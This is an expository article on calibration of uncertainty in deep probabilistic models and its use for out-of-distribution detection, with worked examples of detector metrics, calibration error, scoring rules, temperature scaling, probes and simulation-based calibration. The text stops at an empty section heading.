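# Calibration of Uncertainty in Deep Probabilistic Models and Its Use for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs

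## Layered probabilistic models and what their uncertainty refers to

A deep probabilistic model passes an input through several layers of computation and returns probabilities rather than a single answer. Image classifiers and language models are common examples. Some other kinds also assign probabilities to unobserved quantities inside the network. Users want the model's probabilities to be calibrated, so that answers given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. They also want out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a warning when an input differs from everything in the training data. A model can be well calibrated but poor at OOD detection, or the reverse.

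Suppose a classifier separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and on new cats and dogs it is right 90% of the time when its confidence, the probability of its top-ranked answer, is 90%. Its two outputs must add up to one, so it will label a photograph of an aeroplane as probably a cat, probably a dog, or an even split. Its record on cats and dogs doesn't make these probabilities reliable. Such a model is built on the premise that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, trace the problem to the training objective, which averages the error over the training distribution and so does not control the probabilities anywhere else unless the training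 set includes some OOD examples.

What a number like 90% refers to depends on which part of the model is random.

### Where the randomness sits

The cat-or-dog model is most likely a softmax classifier. Its last layer computes one real number per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A softmax classifier with logits of 2.2 for cat and 0 for dog gives cat a probability of 0.9. Only the output label is modeled as random. Every earlier layer computes activations, which are always the same for the same photograph. A middle layer therefore holds no probabilities of its own, and getting one from it requires a readout, a rule that turns activations into a probability.

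A language model is also a softmax classifier. Its classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and given some text, it returns a probability for each token that might come next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. These probabilities refer to the next token and don't measure how likely the finished sentence is to be true.

In a sigmoid belief network the hidden units are random as well. Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, define it over units $S_i$ that take the value 0 or 1. Each unit switches on with a probability that depends on the units feeding into it:

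$$P(S_i=1\mid \text{parents of } S_i)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}S_j+h_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The $J_{ij}$ are weights and $h_i$ is a bias. If the sum in the brackets is 2, the unit switches on 88% of the time, and the next layer receives the sampled 1 or 0 rather than the probability 0.88. So two runs on the same input can switch on different units.

Merkh and Montúfar (2019), in *Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks*, study the version that takes an input, and they treat each layer as a table of transition probabilities, with one row for each pattern that can arrive and each row adding up to one. With two hidden layers, the output distribution is a sum over every path:

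$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{h_1}\sum_{h_2}p(h_1\mid x)\,p(h_2\mid h_1)\,p(y\mid h_2)$$

Random hidden units let a network's outputs depend on one another. Suppose a network should output 00 half the time and 11 half the time. It cannot do this if its hidden layers are deterministic and it draws the two bits independently, because making each bit 1 half the time makes all four patterns equally likely. One random hidden unit that determines both bits solves the problem.

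A sigmoid belief network defines the probability that a hidden unit was on, given the observed data. This is a posterior probability, meaning it comes from the distribution over unknown quantities after seeing data. But as Saul and colleagues point out, calculating it exactly requires summing $2^{|H|}$ terms for $|H|$ hidden units. A hundred hidden units already give about $10^{30}$ terms, so large, densely connected networks require an approximate posterior.

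A Bayesian neural network moves the randomness to the weights. Training an ordinary network yields one setting of the weights, $w$. The Bayesian version starts from a prior distribution over settings, updates it on the data $\mathcal{D}$, and averages the predictions of all the settings that remain plausible:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

Each $w$ defines a complete network, so this is a weighted average of many networks' predictions. Computing it is intractable in all but the simplest cases, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026). In practice, people average over a limited number of weight settings drawn from an approximate posterior, or over several separately trained networks, called an ensemble. Not every layer needs random weights. In the simplest Bayesian neural network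 Valdenegro-Toro describes, only the output layer has them.

Random weights and random hidden units are easy to confuse because both make a network's internal values vary from run to run, but more training data affects them differently. As the training set grows without limit, the posterior over the weights concentrates and networks sampled from it come to make the same predictions, at least in the standard account that Gillis and Trappenberg give. A hidden unit in a sigmoid belief network stays random however large the training set, because its randomness is part of how the model describes the process that generates the data.

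One can also put a distribution directly on functions instead of on weights. The standard tool is a Gaussian process, which D'Angelo and Henning define as a family of random variables of which any finite subset has a joint Gaussian distribution. The variables here are the values $f(x)$ of an unknown function at each input, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, which makes the values at nearby inputs similar and those at distant inputs nearly independent. The length scale $\ell$ sets what counts as nearby. Under a suitable prior, a Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide.

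A deep Gaussian process, which Andreas Damianou and Neil Lawrence introduced in 2013, stacks these random functions:

$$h_1=f_1(x),\quad h_2=f_2(h_1),\quad y=f_3(h_2)+\text{noise},\qquad f_\ell\sim\mathcal{GP}(0,k_\ell)$$

The function at each layer is random, and so are the intermediate values $h_1$ and $h_2$. A single Gaussian process with Gaussian noise has an exact posterior in closed form. A stack of them does not, because a Gaussian quantity is no longer Gaussian after passing through a random nonlinear function.

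The last kind models the inputs themselves. A hierarchical variational autoencoder describes how an image $x$ might arise from several layers of latent variables, quantities that are never in the data and that the model must infer:

$$p(x,z_1,\dots,z_L)=p(z_L)\,p(z_{L-1}\mid z_L)\cdots p(z_1\mid z_2)\,p(x\mid z_1)$$

$z_L$ can be thought of as setting broad features of the image and each later step as adding detail, although the formula does not require this. Each factor is usually a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, whose mean and spread come from a neural network with fixed weights. A second network, the encoder, takes an image and returns an approximate posterior over the $z$'s. As in a sigmoid belief network, the latent variables and the image are random, but the model need not include a label. A model of this type trained on cats and dogs assigns a probability density to any image,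 including the aeroplane, but does not classify images as cat or dog. In practice, it gives a lower bound on that density.

### Noise and ignorance

A classifier might assign a 50% probability to "cat" because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell, or because the training set had a hundred dogs and only one cat. The first kind of uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, is called aleatoric. The second kind, which is uncertainty about which model is right, is called epistemic, and more data can reduce it.

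The usual way to separate the two in a classifier uses entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes split it evenly. Write $\mathbb{E}_w$ for an average over the posterior, or over the members of an ensemble. Then

$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_w\,p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\,H\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

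The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average of the members' own entropies, and the second is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. This mutual information is how much we would learn about the answer, on average, from being told which member was the right one. For a deep Gaussian process, sampled functions replace sampled weights.

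Ensembles of two members are enough to see how it behaves. The figures below are in bits.

| Probability of "cat" from each member | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The first two ensembles have the same averaged prediction, 50% cat, and therefore the same total uncertainty. In the first, the members are each fairly sure but disagree with one another, so more than half of the total is epistemic. In the second, every member predicts 50%, so none of the total is epistemic. A single softmax classifier gives only one prediction, so its output cannot distinguish these two cases.

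The third row shows a weakness, because the epistemic term almost disappears even though the members still lean opposite ways. Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar criticism by Wimmer and colleagues from 2023, that mutual information can stay low despite real disagreement when members give spread-out but different predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg also insist that the split is a modelling convention and not a property of the data, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the available features. That seems right, since a blurred photograph is irreducibly ambiguous to a model that gets only the photograph, but much less ambiguous to one that also gets the sound of barking.

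The fourth row could be the aeroplane. If both members call it a cat with 90% confidence, the decomposition does not reveal the error. Researchers dispute whether members actually disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Informally, an in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an OOD input comes from a different one. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs and labels can change. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, as when a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given pencil sketches of them. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, such as aeroplanes, and the distribution of inputs changes as well.

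The safety review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples from driving. A vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night faces covariate shift, in which $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the conditions that a car developed for the European market was designed to handle. The review also lists concept shift, in which $p(x)$ stays the same but the correct labels change. A detector that examines only inputs cannot detect concept shift, because the distribution of inputs has not changed.

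Yang and colleagues argue that for most tasks a detector should not flag a sketch of a cat, because we want a classifier to cope with sketches. Every available answer is wrong only when the input belongs to a new class. They define an OOD input as one to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise, which depends on the application. A medical image classifier, for example, may reasonably reject any input that departs from its training distribution, including images from a new scanner. According to the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers reserve the term OOD for new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain. Valdenegro-Toro counts a dog breed missing from the training set as OOD, but it would be in-distribution under a rule that OOD inputs must have labels outside the training set. He also includes new classes in "feature shift", which he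 gives as another name for covariate shift. Two papers that report success at "OOD detection" may therefore address different problems.

OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to spot. For the cat-or-dog model, a fox is near OOD and an aeroplane is far OOD. Researchers usually build tests by pairing datasets. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For a model trained on it, Valdenegro-Toro lists CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in a hundred classes) as near OOD and MNIST (handwritten digits) as far OOD. Near and far are meant to be distances in a feature space, so they depend on the features chosen.

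D'Angelo and Henning state that no universal mathematical definition of an OOD input exists, and they examine the obvious candidates. One could call an input OOD if it lies outside the support of the data distribution, the region where the distribution puts any probability. But natural images occupy a very small part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and a little camera noise is enough to move an image outside it. One could instead set a threshold on the density, but inputs that never occur in the data may still pass. A third option is the typical set, the region into which nearly all samples fall, but this criterion applies to groups of inputs, not to single inputs. For their own study, they count points as OOD if they are unlikely under $p(x)$ or outside its support, but they do not offer this as a meaningful definition. Without a universal definition, guarantees are hard to obtain,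 and evidence for a detector mostly concerns particular pairs of datasets.

### Scoring a detector

Nearly every detector computes a score $s(x)$, flags inputs that score above a threshold as unfamiliar, and accepts the rest. Suppose the score is one minus the classifier's confidence, and we test it on twenty photographs of cats and dogs and five of aeroplanes. Nineteen of the animal photographs score 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.19, and one of a blurred dog scores 0.45. The aeroplanes score 0.105, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.48.

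AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random ID input. The five aeroplanes and 20 animals form 100 pairs. The lowest-scoring aeroplane scores above 10 of the animals, the next three score above 19 each, and the highest scores above all 20. The aeroplane therefore scores higher in 87 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

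FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Here that threshold must accept nineteen of the twenty animals, so it is just above 0.19. One in five aeroplanes also falls below it, which makes FPR@95 20%. The term "false positive" makes sense only if ID inputs count as the positives, which is the convention Yang and colleagues set out for anomaly detection. FPR@95 would mean something different in papers that treat OOD inputs as the positives.

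AUROC and FPR@95 can rank two detectors in opposite orders. Suppose a second detector gives the animals the same scores as the first but gives three of the aeroplanes 0.185 and the other two 0.40 and 0.48. It orders 93 of the 100 pairs correctly, so its AUROC rises to 0.93. But three aeroplanes now fall below the threshold, and FPR@95 rises to 60%. The second detector is therefore worse for someone who has to choose a single threshold.

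Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If one photograph in a thousand shows an aeroplane and the rest show animals, a threshold that accepts 95% of the animals wrongly flags about fifty of them for every aeroplane. *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for such cases, since precision is the share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD.

A detector with a high AUROC can also make bad errors on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The entropy of the network's predictions separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.97. The network still classified some clothing images as digits with very low entropy, and its predictions for some badly formed MNIST digits had high entropy.

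## How calibration is measured at the output and in hidden layers

AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on how a score orders inputs, while calibration depends on the score's actual values. Pulling every confidence toward 0.5 without changing the order would leave AUROC and FPR@95 the same, but a confidence of 0.9 would no longer correspond to the same accuracy.

### The top answer and all the classes

Let $\hat Y$ be a model's top-ranked answer, $\hat P$ its confidence and $Y$ the true label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call the model perfectly calibrated if

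$$P(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1]$$

A model is calibrated if, among all inputs on which its confidence is $p$, a fraction $p$ of its top answers are right. Calibration depends on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a model that is calibrated on daytime photographs can be badly miscalibrated on nighttime ones.

This definition covers only the top answer, so a model can meet it and still give wrong probabilities for individual classes. Suppose the cat-or-dog model always has a confidence of 0.8 and picks each animal equally often. It is right 70% of the time when it picks cat and 90% of the time when it picks dog. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it meets the definition, even though its confidence is too high for cat and too low for dog.

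Lower-ranked answers can matter as well. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. A doctor needs the 10% to be right too. Write $f_k(X)$ for the probability the model gives to class $k$. Per-class calibration requires, for every class,

$$P(Y=k\mid f_k(X)=p)=p$$

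Joint calibration is stricter and conditions on the whole vector of probabilities at once:

$$P(Y=k\mid f(X)=v)=v_k$$

These are equivalent with two classes, but with a thousand, hardly any two inputs receive the same vector, so testing joint calibration directly would need an impossible amount of data. Most of the figures below therefore cover only the top answer.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration errors

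Two predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so the usual approach is to group $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few inputs.

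Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight, and maximum calibration error takes the worst one:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,\qquad \text{MCE}=\max_m\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Take a hundred predictions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
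|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09, and the maximum error is 0.2. Both measures use absolute values, so they don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. This model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.69.

Binning can hide errors. Suppose the 30 predictions in the middle row were 15 at 0.68, all correct, and 15 at 0.72, of which only 6 were correct. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both still 0.7, so its gap is zero. If we split the bin in two, each half has a gap of 0.32, and ECE rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any choice of bins, they can also construct a case where the binned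 error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also found this effect in a recalibrated network tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. With fifteen bins, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02. Using finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice as high.

Small samples instead bias ECE upward. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model had produced the same hundred confidences. It should get 12 of the 20 predictions at 0.6 right, but by chance it will often get 10 or 14, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. Its ECE would average about 0.05, more than half of the 0.09 in the example. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same bias using realistic confidences, which they fitted to a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. They simulated a perfectly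 calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time, and ECE was systematically too high.

Using more bins hides less miscalibration but leaves fewer predictions in each bin, which makes the estimate noisier. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions give less bias than bins of equal width. They recommend one estimator that subtracts an estimate of the noise and another that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Across ten networks, choosing a recalibration method by standard ECE gave the best one three times, and choosing by the second estimator gave it seven times. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that the uncorrected estimator, used as a statistical test, rejects well-calibrated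 models too often. An ECE value is hard to interpret without its sample size and binning rule, and a difference of one percentage point between two papers may not be meaningful.

### Proper scoring rules

To be useful, a calibrated model also needs some ability to tell cases apart. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with a model that returns 0.5 for every image in a dataset of half cats and half dogs.

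A proper scoring rule rewards both. It assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known, and a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. Some penalties that look sensible lack this property. For example, the expected absolute difference $|p-y|$ is linear in $p$, so a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely minimizes it by announcing 100%.

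The logarithmic score, $-\ln p$ for the outcome that occurred, is also proper. Its average over examples is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for classifiers. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does. If an event happens after the forecaster gave it a probability of 0.001, the logarithmic penalty is 6.9, whereas a Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

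The Brier score also splits into parts. Group the predictions by stated probability $p_k$, with $n_k$ predictions and an observed frequency $o_k$ in each group, and let $\bar o$ be the overall frequency. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

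The calibration term is the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency, and higher resolution lowers the score. For the hundred predictions in the table, where the event is "the top answer is right", the score is $0.013-0.023+0.214=0.204$. A forecaster who always stated the overall accuracy of 0.69 would have no calibration error and no resolution, and would score 0.214, slightly worse than the miscalibrated model. Replacing the model's three confidences with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 would reduce the calibration term to zero and the score to 0.191.

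A lower Brier score therefore does not necessarily mean better calibration, because the improvement may be entirely in resolution. The split is exact only when all predictions in a group share one probability; bins that span a range add small extra terms.

### Intervals for numerical predictions

A model that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, has no top answer to check. It can return a distribution, from which one builds intervals. If $C_\alpha(X)$ is the model's interval at level $\alpha$, calibration requires

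$$P\big(Y\in C_\alpha(X)\big)=\alpha$$

so 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. Valdenegro-Toro gives the counterpart of a reliability diagram, which builds intervals at several levels and plots the share of true values inside them against the level. Small errors in the spread show up clearly. If a model has the right mean but reports half the right standard deviation, its 90% intervals cover only 59% of the values, assuming Gaussian errors.

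Like the rainfall forecaster, a temperature model can ignore its input and still have perfect coverage, by always giving the interval that spans the middle 90% of all past temperatures. Average coverage can also be right when intervals are too wide on easy inputs and too narrow on hard ones. So coverage needs to be reported with the width of the intervals, or with a proper score for the whole distribution.

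One can test all levels at once by computing, for each case, the probability the model gave to values below the observed value. If the predictions are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A test for hidden quantities, described below, uses the same idea.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most popular repair for a miscalibrated classifier, and it adjusts a single number. First train the classifier and freeze it. Then run it on labelled examples from outside the training set and keep the logits. Divide all of them by a positive number $T$, the temperature:

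$$p_T(y=c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

We choose the $T$ that minimises the cross-entropy on those examples and use it for every new input. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. For the photograph with logits of 2.2 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.75.

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ doesn't change which one is largest, so the classifier's answers and accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. It also shows that the fitting problem has exactly one solution if the held-out set contains at least one mistake. If there are no mistakes, which can happen by chance in a small held-out set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the model becomes fully confident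 in every answer. The paper suggests forbidding temperatures below 1, which prevents the procedure from raising confidence.

A single temperature can't calibrate every group of predictions. Suppose the hundred predictions in the table are the held-out set of a two-class model. The best temperature is about 1.56, which turns confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.80, 0.63 and 0.56. ECE falls from 0.09 to about 0.055. The largest group is now almost perfectly calibrated, but the group that was calibrated before has a gap of 0.07 between confidence and accuracy. The last group stays overconfident because it is right only 40% of the time, and no temperature can lower a two-class model's confidence in its top answer below 50%.

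### Overconfidence in 2017 and afterwards

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test whether binary predictions were calibrated. Guo and colleagues popularized it in deep learning. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its accuracy. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix instead of one number, overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

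Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated in these experiments, as were networks with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, but they offer a plausible mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. Late in training on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the probabilities the network assigned to test images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy.

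Later measurements do not support a general rule that modern networks are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a newer model, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was easy to fix.

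Temperature scaling worked only near the data used to fit it. Shifts in the inputs tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the newer models' underconfidence. Their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on a new version of the ImageNet test set, while the older models' ECE rose. Temperature scaling on clean images removes the underconfidence that offset the shift. It raised the ECE of EVA, another newer model, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of image corruption.

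Results for language models are also mixed. Mattei and Loureiro cite 2025 work by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, which found that language models are somewhat well calibrated after pretraining, both on the next token and on answers to questions. Later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning before answering both worsen calibration. The direction and degree of miscalibration seem to depend more on the training recipe and data than on model depth or size.

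### What "a calibrated layer" can mean

All of these measures compare an output with a label, but datasets have no labels for a hidden layer's activations. Calling a hidden layer calibrated can mean any of three things, each of which needs a different ground truth.

| Claim | Compared with | Ground truth needed |
|---|---|---|
| A readout from the layer is calibrated | Observed outcomes | Labelled data |
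| The layer's latent probabilities are accurate | The same model's exact posterior | An exact calculation, a trusted reference, or simulations from the model |
| Intervals for the layer's function cover it | The function that generated the data | Synthetic data with known hidden functions |

A network can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. Only the claim about readouts makes sense for an ordinary softmax classifier, because its hidden layers are deterministic.

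### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations, usually a linear one. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version to study what each layer contributes. Freeze the network, record the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ for a set of labelled inputs, and fit

$$p(y\mid h_\ell)=\text{softmax}(Wh_\ell+b)$$

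Every calibration measure used for outputs also applies to the probe's probabilities on held-out labelled inputs. The labels can come from the network's own task or from any other question with known answers, such as whether a sentence is true.

The measured ECE depends on both the layer and the probe. Two probes on the same layer can have very different ECEs, and temperature scaling can change a probe's ECE without changing the layer. A probe trained on labels may also use information that the rest of the network never uses. A well-calibrated probe therefore shows that good probabilities can be computed from the layer's activations, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that information.

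Language models allow a readout that needs no training. In a typical transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds an update to a running vector, $h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$, and a final map turns the last vector into logits. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist presented in *interpreting GPT*, applies the final map early:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

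LayerNorm is a normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces one logit per token. The formula amounts to setting all the remaining updates to zero. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the resulting guesses often became sensible by the middle layers and then converged on the final answer.

The method assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one. According to the original post, a network could rotate its vectors at each layer, keep all the information and perform the same computation, but the lens would return nonsense. Real models come close enough to this to make the lens unreliable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in two other models the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

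They also measured bias by comparing the average probability of each token under the lens with its average under the final layer. In the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, these averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the final layers of a small and a large model from one family differed by only 0.0068 bits. If a readout is calibrated for every token, its average probability for each token equals that token's frequency. So if the final layer's averages are roughly right, a lens with a bias this large cannot be calibrated.

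Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before applying the final map:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation, and the correction removed most of the bias. The tuned lens is trained to match the final layer's distribution rather than the actual next token. This discourages it from learning extra information from labels, as a probe might, but if the final layer is overconfident, a perfect tuned lens will be too. A test of the lens's calibration must therefore use the actual next tokens.

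### Latent probabilities and the exact posterior

In a network with random hidden units, one can compare the hidden layer's probabilities with the exact posterior. Take two independent hidden units, each on with probability 0.5, and one visible unit that is on whenever at least one hidden unit is. If the visible unit is on, three of the four hidden patterns remain, all equally likely, and each hidden unit is on in two of them. The exact posterior probability that a given hidden unit is on is therefore 2/3. An approximate method that returns 0.9 is overconfident about that unit, and one can tell this without knowing whether the unit was "really" on.

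The same enumeration is still easy with twenty hidden units, which have about a million patterns, but it is not easy for large networks or for the weights of a Bayesian neural network. For weights, the usual reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method whose draws approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Gillis and Trappenberg report that runs that use the full training set at every step are the gold standard, and that approximations that need less computation often differ from them substantially.

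Simulation-based calibration (SBC) avoids the need for a reference. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, start from the fact that a simulation has known hidden values. Draw a value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and simulate data $\tilde y$ from it. Give only the data to the inference method and collect $L$ samples from the posterior it returns. Then count how many of them fall below the true value:

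$$r=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf 1[\theta_l<\tilde\theta]$$

Repeating this many times gives a histogram of the ranks $r$. If the inference is exact, every rank from 0 to $L$ is equally likely, because, given the simulated data, the true value and the $L$ samples are all draws from the same posterior. With nine samples and a thousand repetitions, each of the ten ranks should come up about a hundred times, and counts outside roughly 76 to 124 would be suspicious.

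The shape of the histogram helps diagnose the problem. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside all the samples too often, and the ranks pile up at both ends in a U shape. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which a hump in the middle indicates overestimated uncertainty. A sloped histogram suggests that the posteriors are too high or too low.

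Repetition is essential because a single simulated truth can be misleading. Talts and colleagues give an example in which an unknown mean has a standard normal prior and the data equal the mean plus standard normal noise. The true mean is 0, but an unlucky draw gives a data value of 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away. Faulty code that uses variances of 10 instead of 1 gives a standard deviation of about 2.2, so it appears to recover the truth better than the correct code does.

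The computing time SBC needs depends on whether it tests latent variables or weights. In a hierarchical variational autoencoder, one can draw latent variables from the prior, generate an image, run the encoder and rank each latent variable without retraining. Testing a posterior over weights requires a new inference run on a new dataset for every repetition. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) calls this nested simulation and identifies computing time as the method's main burden.

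A flat histogram can also come from poor inference. *GenSBI* (2026) warns that a method that ignores the data and returns the prior will pass the rank test, like the forecaster who always announces 30%. Ranking the likelihood of the data instead of the hidden value can detect this failure. The basic test also examines only one quantity at a time. According to the guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), it passes when each quantity is right on its own but the dependence between them is wrong. This matters for layered models because a common approximation treats layers as independent. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), 999 simulations gave flat histograms for the individual parameters, which did not reveal that the data could barely distinguish two of them.

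Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior SBC* that errors can also cancel across the prior, so a method biased upward in one region and downward in another may still give a flat histogram. They propose drawing hidden values from the posterior for the real data instead of from the prior. One then simulates additional data from these values, runs inference on the real and simulated data together, and computes the ranks as before. In a model with 50 groups of five observations each, this version detected a problem that the original had missed even with many repetitions.

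Both versions test only whether the posterior is computed correctly. If the network's model of how images are generated is wrong, even its exact posterior can be wrong about real images, and SBC will not detect the error.

### Coverage of a layer's function

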